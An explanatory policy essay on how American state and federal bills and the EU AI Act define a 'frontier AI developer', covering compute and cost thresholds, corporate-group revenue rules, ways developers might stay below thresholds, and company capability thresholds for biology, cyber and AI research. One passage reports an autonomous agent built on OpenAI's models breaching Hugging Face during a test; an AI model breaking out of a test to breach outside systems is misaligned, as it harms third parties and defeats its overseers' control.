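# Defining "frontier AI developer" in law: compute and capability thresholds, corporate groups, and hosts and platforms

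## What a legal definition of a frontier developer has to settle

In recent American law, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or has begun to train, one of the largest general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute regulating these developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report that compares the three statutes, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common features. A safety framework is a developer's own written account of how it looks for severe risks and what it does about them. The European Union regulates much the same companies under different names, and several bills are before Congress. All of these laws and bills place duties only on those who meet a definition, so a company that falls just outside a statute's definition has no duties under it, whatever its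 model can do.

At least one proposal leaves the definition open. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026, would require every AI company to hold a public charter, and those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out, the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that adapts a chatbot for its customers would need a charter. The states have been more careful, but they still have work to do. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

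### The technical words

A large language model consists mostly of many billions of numbers, called weights. It produces its output by doing arithmetic on the weights and whatever the user typed. To train a model, a developer starts with more or less random weights, runs the model on a huge quantity of text or other data, measures how far the output misses its target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the miss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. This is why the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier developers, lists unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident in its own right.

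The same bill has a workable definition of a foundation model, the broad class whose largest members these laws cover. The developer must have trained the model on a broad data set and designed it for general output, and the model must be adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only reads chest X-rays doesn't meet these conditions, however large it is.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A law firm, for example, might train a finished model on thousands of contracts, shifting its weights slightly towards legal drafting. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well, also changes the weights after the first training run. Both complicate a legal definition because they add to the total compute used to train a model, and because someone other than the original developer can do them.

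That total is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed.) California's threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to reach it. Twenty thousand such chips would need about 58 days if they were never idle, but in practice they often are, so it would take longer.

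Many developers rent those chips from cloud companies, and many sell access to their finished models through them. A host is a company that supplies computing, storage or access for a model that someone else trained. A corporation can be both a host and a developer. Amazon, for example, provides computing infrastructure, offers AI models through its Bedrock service, and develops its own Nova models, according to Broadband Breakfast.

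### Five parts of a coverage definition

A legal definition of who must comply has up to five parts. A model test identifies the models the law covers, and a developer test specifies the act that makes someone a developer of such a model. A size test separates rich developers from poor ones, and a group rule determines whose money counts towards that test. Exclusions exempt some people or activities. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, fits four of these parts into three nested definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The California Department of Technology reprints the definitions on its website.

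Take an invented company, Larkmoor, which has two hundred staff, rents all its chips, and wants to build a general-purpose model. It plans 9 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning afterwards. Neither figure crosses California's line. The sum does, and the sum is what counts, because SB 53 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. So Larkmoor's model passes the model test. (A legislature could instead ask what the model is able to do, for instance whether it can help to make a biological weapon, and Larkmoor could not answer that before the model existed.)

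California's developer test reaches a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. Larkmoor therefore becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts the run, months before it has anything to sell. On the natural reading, the cloud company that supplies the chips does not become one, because the training is someone else's. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would apply at a later stage, to the operator that offers a system to others, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Larkmoor would not be covered by that bill as long as it kept the model to itself.

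The definition also has to settle whose revenue counts. Larkmoor earned $40 million last year, well under California's $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer, so on its own it would have only the lighter duties. But SB 53 counts a developer's revenues "together with its affiliates", which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. If Larkmoor belonged to a holding company that also owned a marine insurer with revenues of $900 million, Larkmoor would count as a large frontier developer, even if the insurer had never worked on an AI model.

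Larkmoor would get the opposite result under the FRONTIER Act. That bill also counts affiliates, but its lowest tier for large developers requires at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months, in addition to a modest revenue. If the whole group has spent $300 million, Larkmoor remains an ordinary frontier developer. The results differ for the same model because California's test is based on the group's revenue, while the federal test is based mostly on its AI spending.

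Exclusions are easy to miss because drafters do not always put them in the coverage definition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly exempted accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research. California's three definitions contain no such clause, and neither does the definitions section of the FRONTIER Act. Other exclusions are in the definition of an incident or of deployment, and can have much the same effect.

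The AI Kill Switch Act seems not to cover the breach that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that an operator offers to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

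### Which texts are law and which are proposals

American drafters have copied one another a good deal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026. It finds their definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer largely aligned, though the federal draft added a revenue threshold for frontier developers generally. Utah's HB 286 also paired a compute threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold. It died in the state Senate this year after the White House called it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The European law's drafters instead began with rules for AI products and "scrambled" in 2023 to fit generative models in, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

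| Instrument | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 | Parts of its coverage definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Model, developer, size, group |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar duties | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely the Californian pattern, with an academic exemption in the text of 2025 |
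| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties | Enacted in 2026 | Largely the Californian pattern |
| EU AI Act | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, heavier where a model poses "systemic risk" | In force; model duties apply since August 2025 | Model, developer (the "provider"), exclusion for scientific research; no size test |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frameworks, audits, licensed outside verifiers, emergency orders | Bill in House committee since July 2026; revision under way | Model, developer, size in two tiers, group |
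| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A duty to keep a means of shutdown; federal shutdown orders | Bill in House committee | Model (by cost of training), developer (by offering the system), size (by revenue from that system) |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also proposed a draft bill. The draft has no legal force, but it shows how a company that expects regulation would define a frontier developer.

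Two different summaries of the FRONTIER Act are in circulation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text, from Trahan's office, says that the clause on state law would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the kind of statute the clause addresses. The June draft had also raised the prospect of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft's wording could preempt all three state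 laws.

On 19 November Trahan released a new section-by-section document that reverses the clause, so that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the change and says the full text had not been released as of 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. None of these accounts mentions a new definition of who is covered.

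So the November document is one sponsor's explanation of a revision. It has not amended H.R. 9925, and it does not provide the wording of a legal definition. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was treating the revised act as a bill under consideration, with Obernolte "not formally on the new bill", so a text may have appeared by then. The July wording remains the safer one to analyse. Either version has little time to pass, because unpassed bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

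The change of direction on state law affects how many definitions a developer has to follow. Under the July clause, there might eventually have been only one American definition. Under the November approach there would be at least four, and somebody would have to decide whether a state law with the same duties but a wider definition is "more protective". The answer would matter to Larkmoor, which counts as large in California and small in Washington.

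The Senate is negotiating its own text, associated with John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The September draft included a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), who relays a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft can still change, so it does not yet settle who would have to comply. In December, Hashim and colleagues left it out of their count of serious frontier bills, which had three entries: the revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would displace stronger state laws.

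### The tests that California set for its own definitions

Unusually, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update them (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.14). Under the same section, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The law's numerical thresholds may not always match these purposes. If computing becomes cheap enough, a company could pass 10^26 operations while still years behind the leaders.

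In making its recommendations the Department must take five things into account:

- Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, California's should align with it so far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state act.
- Input from stakeholders, among them academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The Department accepted comments until the end of May 2026.
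- How far a person can tell, before beginning to train or deploy a model, whether the definition will apply, with earlier determinations preferred where possible.
- How complex it is to work out whether a person or model is covered, with simpler determinations preferred.
- Whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

The first two concern the Department's preparatory work. The other three are qualities of the definition itself, namely foreseeability, simplicity and verifiability by outsiders. They are good criteria for judging any of the instruments in the table.

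The FRONTIER Act supplies a fourth criterion, fit to risk. The bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce adjust its thresholds by regulation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the adjusted definitions should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out those whose activities do not. This criterion seems the most important of the four, because a definition could be foreseeable, simple and verifiable and still catch the wrong companies. However, the Under Secretary may only increase the thresholds, which partly defeats the criterion. If a dangerous developer turns out to fall below them, the Under Secretary cannot bring it within the definition by regulation.

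California's Department has even less power. It can only recommend changes, so an outdated definition stays in force until the Legislature passes a new one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the developer definition by regulation, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes that met opponents' concerns.

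The four yardsticks conflict, as Larkmoor's case shows. The model test is simple to state and foreseeable, because Larkmoor's engineers know the planned number of operations before the run begins, but an outsider would have to ask Larkmoor or its cloud host for the figure. The group's accountants also know last year's group revenue in advance, though outsiders may find it hard to establish if the holding company is private and the chain of ownership long. A test of what the model can do would track the risk most closely, but Larkmoor could not apply it to itself until training was over. The insurer's premiums are some evidence of what the group can afford to spend on compliance, but not of whether the model is dangerous.

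## Training compute as the test for a frontier model

The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions under which AI developers would have to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

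By the start of 2025, the Secretary had still not set the conditions and no known model had exceeded the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos reported in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). President Trump rescinded the order that January. California legislators had already used its threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that preceded SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 covered a model if training it both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations.

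In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no cost condition but still relies on the number of computations.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The original bill paired 10^26 with compute costs above $100 million, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's model test almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison found that Illinois's definition largely aligns with both. The FRONTIER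 Act would return the 10^26 threshold to federal policy. California's law, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act all omit the lower threshold for biological models.

The European threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer has some room to contest this presumption. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using benchmarks and other technical tools or by its own decision. The American texts have no equivalent provision, so they do not cover a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever its capabilities.

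### What goes into the count

SB 53 adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run, as in Larkmoor's case. It also counts compute used for other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's rule is the same.

Engineers usually estimate training compute, the number of operations in a training run, as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce its output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the active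 parameters.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations in a model's first training run. That is six times the European threshold of 10^25 but well below the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses the American threshold about four-fifths of the way through the second run.

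Whether the developer crosses the threshold here depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them, at about six. If each generated token is used once for training, generation accounts for a quarter of the run's compute. A developer who left it out would report 3.75 × 10^25 for the second run and 9.75 × 10^25 in all, just under the threshold. The more natural reading includes generation, since reinforcement learning requires it, but the state texts don't explicitly settle the question. The European text is more explicit on a related point. Recital 111 counts activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation, in which a model writes training material for itself or another model.

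The FRONTIER Act has a different problem. The U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026 includes any "substantial modification" in the compute count, but separately defines the phrase as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. Releasing weights involves no training. The definition also presupposes that the model is already a frontier model, which is what the count is meant to determine. This looks like a drafting mistake. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, and could perhaps correct the mistake in those criteria.

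There is also a question about whose operations to add up when one company fine-tunes another's model. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models. If the count under SB 53 is cumulative across companies, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If it is not, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build products with capabilities near the frontier on other people's open-weight models and stay outside the law. (The EU has a separate rule for downstream modifiers, set at one-third of the original model's compute.)

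By the same arithmetic, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of DNA would take about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Its developer would have had to report under the biological threshold in Biden's order, but that is only about 1/800 of the compute needed to reach SB 53's threshold. SB 53 would probably not cover a larger version either, because training only on DNA hardly meets the law's requirement of a broad data set.

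### A threshold in dollars

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) measures computing by its cost instead of the number of operations. It would cover an AI system developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. price of cloud computing, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security.

A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time delivers 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, the model above, which takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations, needs about 76 million chip-hours. The cost depends on the hourly rent, which varies with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract. The prices below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

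| Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost of 1.1 × 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $229 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| $2 | $153 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1 | $76 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |

At $2 an hour, the model is covered and the federal threshold is stricter than California's. Below about $1.31, the model is no longer covered, and at $1 the federal threshold is looser than California's. Faster chips have the same effect as lower prices, because doubling the speed at the same hourly price halves the cost of a given run.

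A cost test therefore becomes looser over time even if no one amends it. This has some merit if the aim is to spare small companies, because the test still selects expensive projects as computing gets cheaper. But cheaper chips don't make a model safer, and a company in 2030 might train a copy of today's most capable model for less than $100 million.

The bill also sets no date for pricing the compute. SB 1047 used prices at the start of training, so a developer could work out once whether it was covered and rely on the answer. The words "would exceed" in the Kill Switch Act seem to allow the Secretary to price an old training run at current rates, which would mean a system could be covered one year and not the next without any change to its weights.

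In other respects the federal test is wider than the state one. It applies to any "artificial intelligence system", general-purpose or not, so a very expensive self-driving system could meet it. The word "developed" may also cover costs that a count of training operations leaves out, such as preliminary experiments and failed runs. The test is no easier for outsiders to check, because they would still need to know how many operations or chip-hours the developer used, and then agree on a price.

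### How well compute tracks danger

The case for a compute threshold depends on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. If more compute makes a model more generally capable, and more capable models can cause harm in more ways, then a threshold is an easy way to select the models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo and Villalobos defend it in roughly these terms, as a simple but imprecise filter.

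Each step in that argument is weaker than it looks. Scaling laws mostly describe how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone hack a power company. They also describe results for a fixed training method, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, so a company could reach it at an eighth of the threshold.

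In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. The statute also encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. So it seems fairest to read the 10^26 threshold as an attempt to identify the leading developers, on the assumption that new dangers will appear there first, and not as a claim that models below it are safe.

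Training compute is an imperfect measure even for identifying the leading models. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, judged in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. If Epoch is right, a regulator ranking the two by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

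That example also shows how little information outsiders have. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch's database to count around 20 models above 10^25 operations, and they warned that the real number might be higher because many developers do not release the figures. For the closed models of 2026, public estimates are mostly missing. A developer knows its own total, and a regulator with the power to demand that figure can get it, but a journalist or a rival company usually cannot tell whether a model near the line has crossed it. External verifiability is one of the qualities California asked its Department of Technology to look for.

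### Four ways to stay below the line

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to the compute that a law counts. They wrote about Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act and SB 1047, before SB 53 passed, and the newer state laws already address some of these techniques.

It was unclear whether the executive order counted fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. If it did not, a developer could have stopped just below the threshold and continued training under the name of fine-tuning. SB 53 and RAISE now prevent this by counting all later training. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that counting all fine-tuning would go too far, because it typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute and is extremely common. At the time, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions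 of Meta's Llama models alone. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

The 15% minimum comes from a scaling law. In the data they used, a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, and random variation in the error is about 1%. An improvement of 2% is therefore large enough to be confident that it is real, and it requires 14.4% more compute (0.98 raised to the power of −1/0.15 is 1.144), which they rounded up to 15%. But the smallest detectable improvement in predicting text need not be where a dangerous new ability appears. Their footnotes contain a counterexample, a method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. California's rule avoids this problem by having no minimum. It also suits current practice better, since reinforcement learning can now be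 a large part of total training compute. In the worked example, reinforcement learning uses 83% as much compute as the original run and would count under either rule.

**Reusing a model as a teacher.** In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student benefits from the teacher's training without needing as much compute of its own. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and another experiment produced a student with a fiftieth of the compute. In related reinforcement learning methods, a trained agent guides a new one. In one study, the new agent needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and it went on to surpass that agent.

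The troubling case is an "incognito" teacher, Pistillo and Villalobos's term for a model above the threshold that its developer never releases and uses only to produce a student below it. SB 53 only partly addresses this case. Training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer, even without a release, and a large frontier developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies when a developer deploys a frontier model. A student that the developer trained from scratch with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, unless a court were to treat distillation as a "material modification" of the teacher. If a different company distils the student from answers it bought, SB 53 seems to cover neither the student nor that company.

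Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes. A law could cover any student model whose teacher exceeded the compute threshold. Or it could divide the threshold by the compute saved, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten, giving 10^25 for reused models in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The first fix is better targeted, though a company that distils from someone else's closed model may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher. The second depends on an unreliable estimate. Some of the evidence for a tenfold saving concerns how much smaller the student is than its teacher, not how much less compute its training takes, and one of their own examples, a 60% reduction in compute, is a saving of only two and a half times.

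**Model expansion.** A developer can add new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training, which uses less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Reported savings range from 20% to 76%. If the original training and the expansion together exceed 10^26, the state counting rule should cover the expanded model, since adding and training new parameters is plainly a material modification. If the savings keep the total below 10^26, no rule covers it. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 for a cautious regulator.

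A developer can make a trained model more capable by using more compute when running it, which is called inference. One method is to have the model attempt a programming problem a thousand times and select the best attempt. In one coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute generally reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. The reduction can be much larger for mathematics and code, but each answer then takes even more compute.

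None of the laws they reviewed counts inference compute, and neither does SB 53. They recommend converting inference compute above the usual amount into its training equivalent and adding that to the training compute. By their conversion, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with a thousand times the usual inference compute would count as a 10^26 model.

This is the hardest of their remedies to put into law. The customer may choose how much inference to use, and the amount can change from one request to the next, so the same model could count as a frontier model for one customer but not for another. The developer could not know before training whether the model would qualify. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that heavy inference is expensive to offer to millions of users, which may discourage developers from relying on it to avoid a threshold. But that cost does little to limit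 the danger, because an attacker looking for one serious software flaw may need only a few answers produced with heavy inference.

Taken together, the repairs would replace one number with several, each depending on how the developer made the model and on an estimate of what the method saved. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that nobody designed to measure such savings. A fixed total for all training done by one developer, as in the state laws, leaves distillation and inference open but at least gives that developer a sum it can do. (Splitting a run between sister companies is a separate evasion, and closing it depends on how a law treats corporate groups.)

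An early draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, would also have covered models trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have kept pace with improvements in training methods, but it would have required developers to predict benchmark results before training. The final bill did not include it.

### Who may move the numbers

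Since no fixed number will suit for long, a good deal depends on who can change it and how.

| Instrument | Who acts | What can change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | The number of operations, upwards only | Review at least every two years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, by rule | The definition of a covered system | Within 90 days of enactment, then every year |
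| SB 53 | The Legislature, after a recommendation from the Department of Technology | Anything | Recommendations every year, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, as of early 2025 | European Commission, by delegated act | The number, in either direction, with added benchmarks and indicators | As technology develops |

A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law, so no new law is needed. New York has an arrangement similar to California's, under which an office in its Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report from January 2028 that includes any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act.

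The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise thresholds but never lower them, which is odd given that the factors the Under Secretary must consider include advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better hardware makes 10^26 operations cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold, which may be a reason to raise it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a company reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, then after two years, when the first review would be due, a model could match a 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The Under Secretary could publish that finding, but Congress would have to amend the act to lower the threshold.

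The sponsors may have wanted to reassure developers that an official could not suddenly extend the law to them. But the bill also delays any new threshold until at least 180 days after publication and applies it only to obligations arising from then on. These protections would seem to give developers fair warning of a lower threshold, so the one-way rule adds little predictability and considerably limits the law's coverage.

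At the other extreme, the Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to update the definition every year, considering factors that include a system's capabilities, how its operator deploys it and how its weights are made available. Apart from an exemption for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use, the bill puts few limits on the new definition, so the Secretary could drop the $100 million test altogether. A company might begin a long training run outside the definition and be covered by the time the system was ready to sell.

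California's process is slow, but the Department of Technology could recommend a different kind of test, not only a new number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, advised policymakers to provide for "revising or replacing metrics if needed" as well as changing their values. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could use regulations to change only the size of the existing thresholds.

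## Capability thresholds for cyber, biology and autonomous research

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a duty or safeguard begins. AI companies wrote the best-known thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework.

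The table below paraphrases OpenAI's version of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025, and the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. It also paraphrases Anthropic's 2026 system cards. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks, usually published when it releases the model. All three companies revise these documents, so anyone who needs exact wording for a statute or contract should check for later versions.

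| Domain and level | Trigger | Baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI High | Meaningful help that enables a novice with a basic technical background to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI's leadership |
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | No date in the threshold | OpenAI's leadership |
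| Biology and chemistry: Anthropic CB-1 | Significant help that enables people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons | No date in the threshold | Anthropic's leadership |
| Biology and chemistry: Anthropic CB-2 | Significant help that enables, for example, an expert team with moderate resources to make and use new weapons | Damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Anthropic's leadership |
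| Biology and chemistry (also nuclear and radiological): Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No date in the threshold | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Cyber: OpenAI High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Existing limits on attackers | OpenAI's leadership |
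| Cyber: OpenAI Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No date in the threshold | OpenAI's leadership |
| Cyber: Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No date in the threshold | Google's internal governance bodies |
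| AI research: OpenAI High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's leadership |
| AI research: OpenAI Critical | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | Pace of progress in 2024 | OpenAI's leadership |
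| AI research: Anthropic | Doubles the pace of AI progress, and sustains it | Average pace from 2018 to 2024 | Anthropic's leadership |
| AI research: Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially speeds up AI progress | Historical rates | Google's internal governance bodies |
| AI research: Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The human team | Google's internal governance bodies |

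The table has no cyber row for Anthropic because its February 2026 policy sets no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, although the company tests its models' hacking ability and reports the results.

### How the thresholds work

Most of the biology thresholds concern uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could get without it. The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial with two groups. Suppose a company gives 100 novices an internet connection and another 100 the same connection plus the model, and asks both groups to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Five people succeed in the first group and fifteen in the second. The model has tripled the success rate, but 85 of the 100 people who used it still failed. OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" help and Anthropic's "significant" help, but neither company gives a number,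 so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether this result meets either threshold.

The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If the group may use the previous model, five successive models could each raise the success rate by three percentage points without any one looking like a large step, even though together they add fifteen points. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing every model with the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. This baseline is hard to apply because researchers running a trial in 2026 have to reconstruct what a person could have done five years earlier.

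For cyber, the two OpenAI levels differ in how well defended the target is and how much the model does alone. A model would reach High if it automated routine break-ins at reasonably well-defended companies. It would reach Critical if, for instance, it found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many hardened systems and turned them into working attacks. Google DeepMind's previous framework had a more measurable cyber threshold, which was a reduction in the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 version replaced that figure with a judgment about severe harm.

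The thresholds for AI research are the closest to being numerical. Anthropic's would require about two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. One criterion for OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up relative to 2024. A laboratory moving at three times its old pace would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's numerical one, even if both companies used the same baseline. It might still meet OpenAI's other criterion for Critical if its system counted as a superhuman research scientist.

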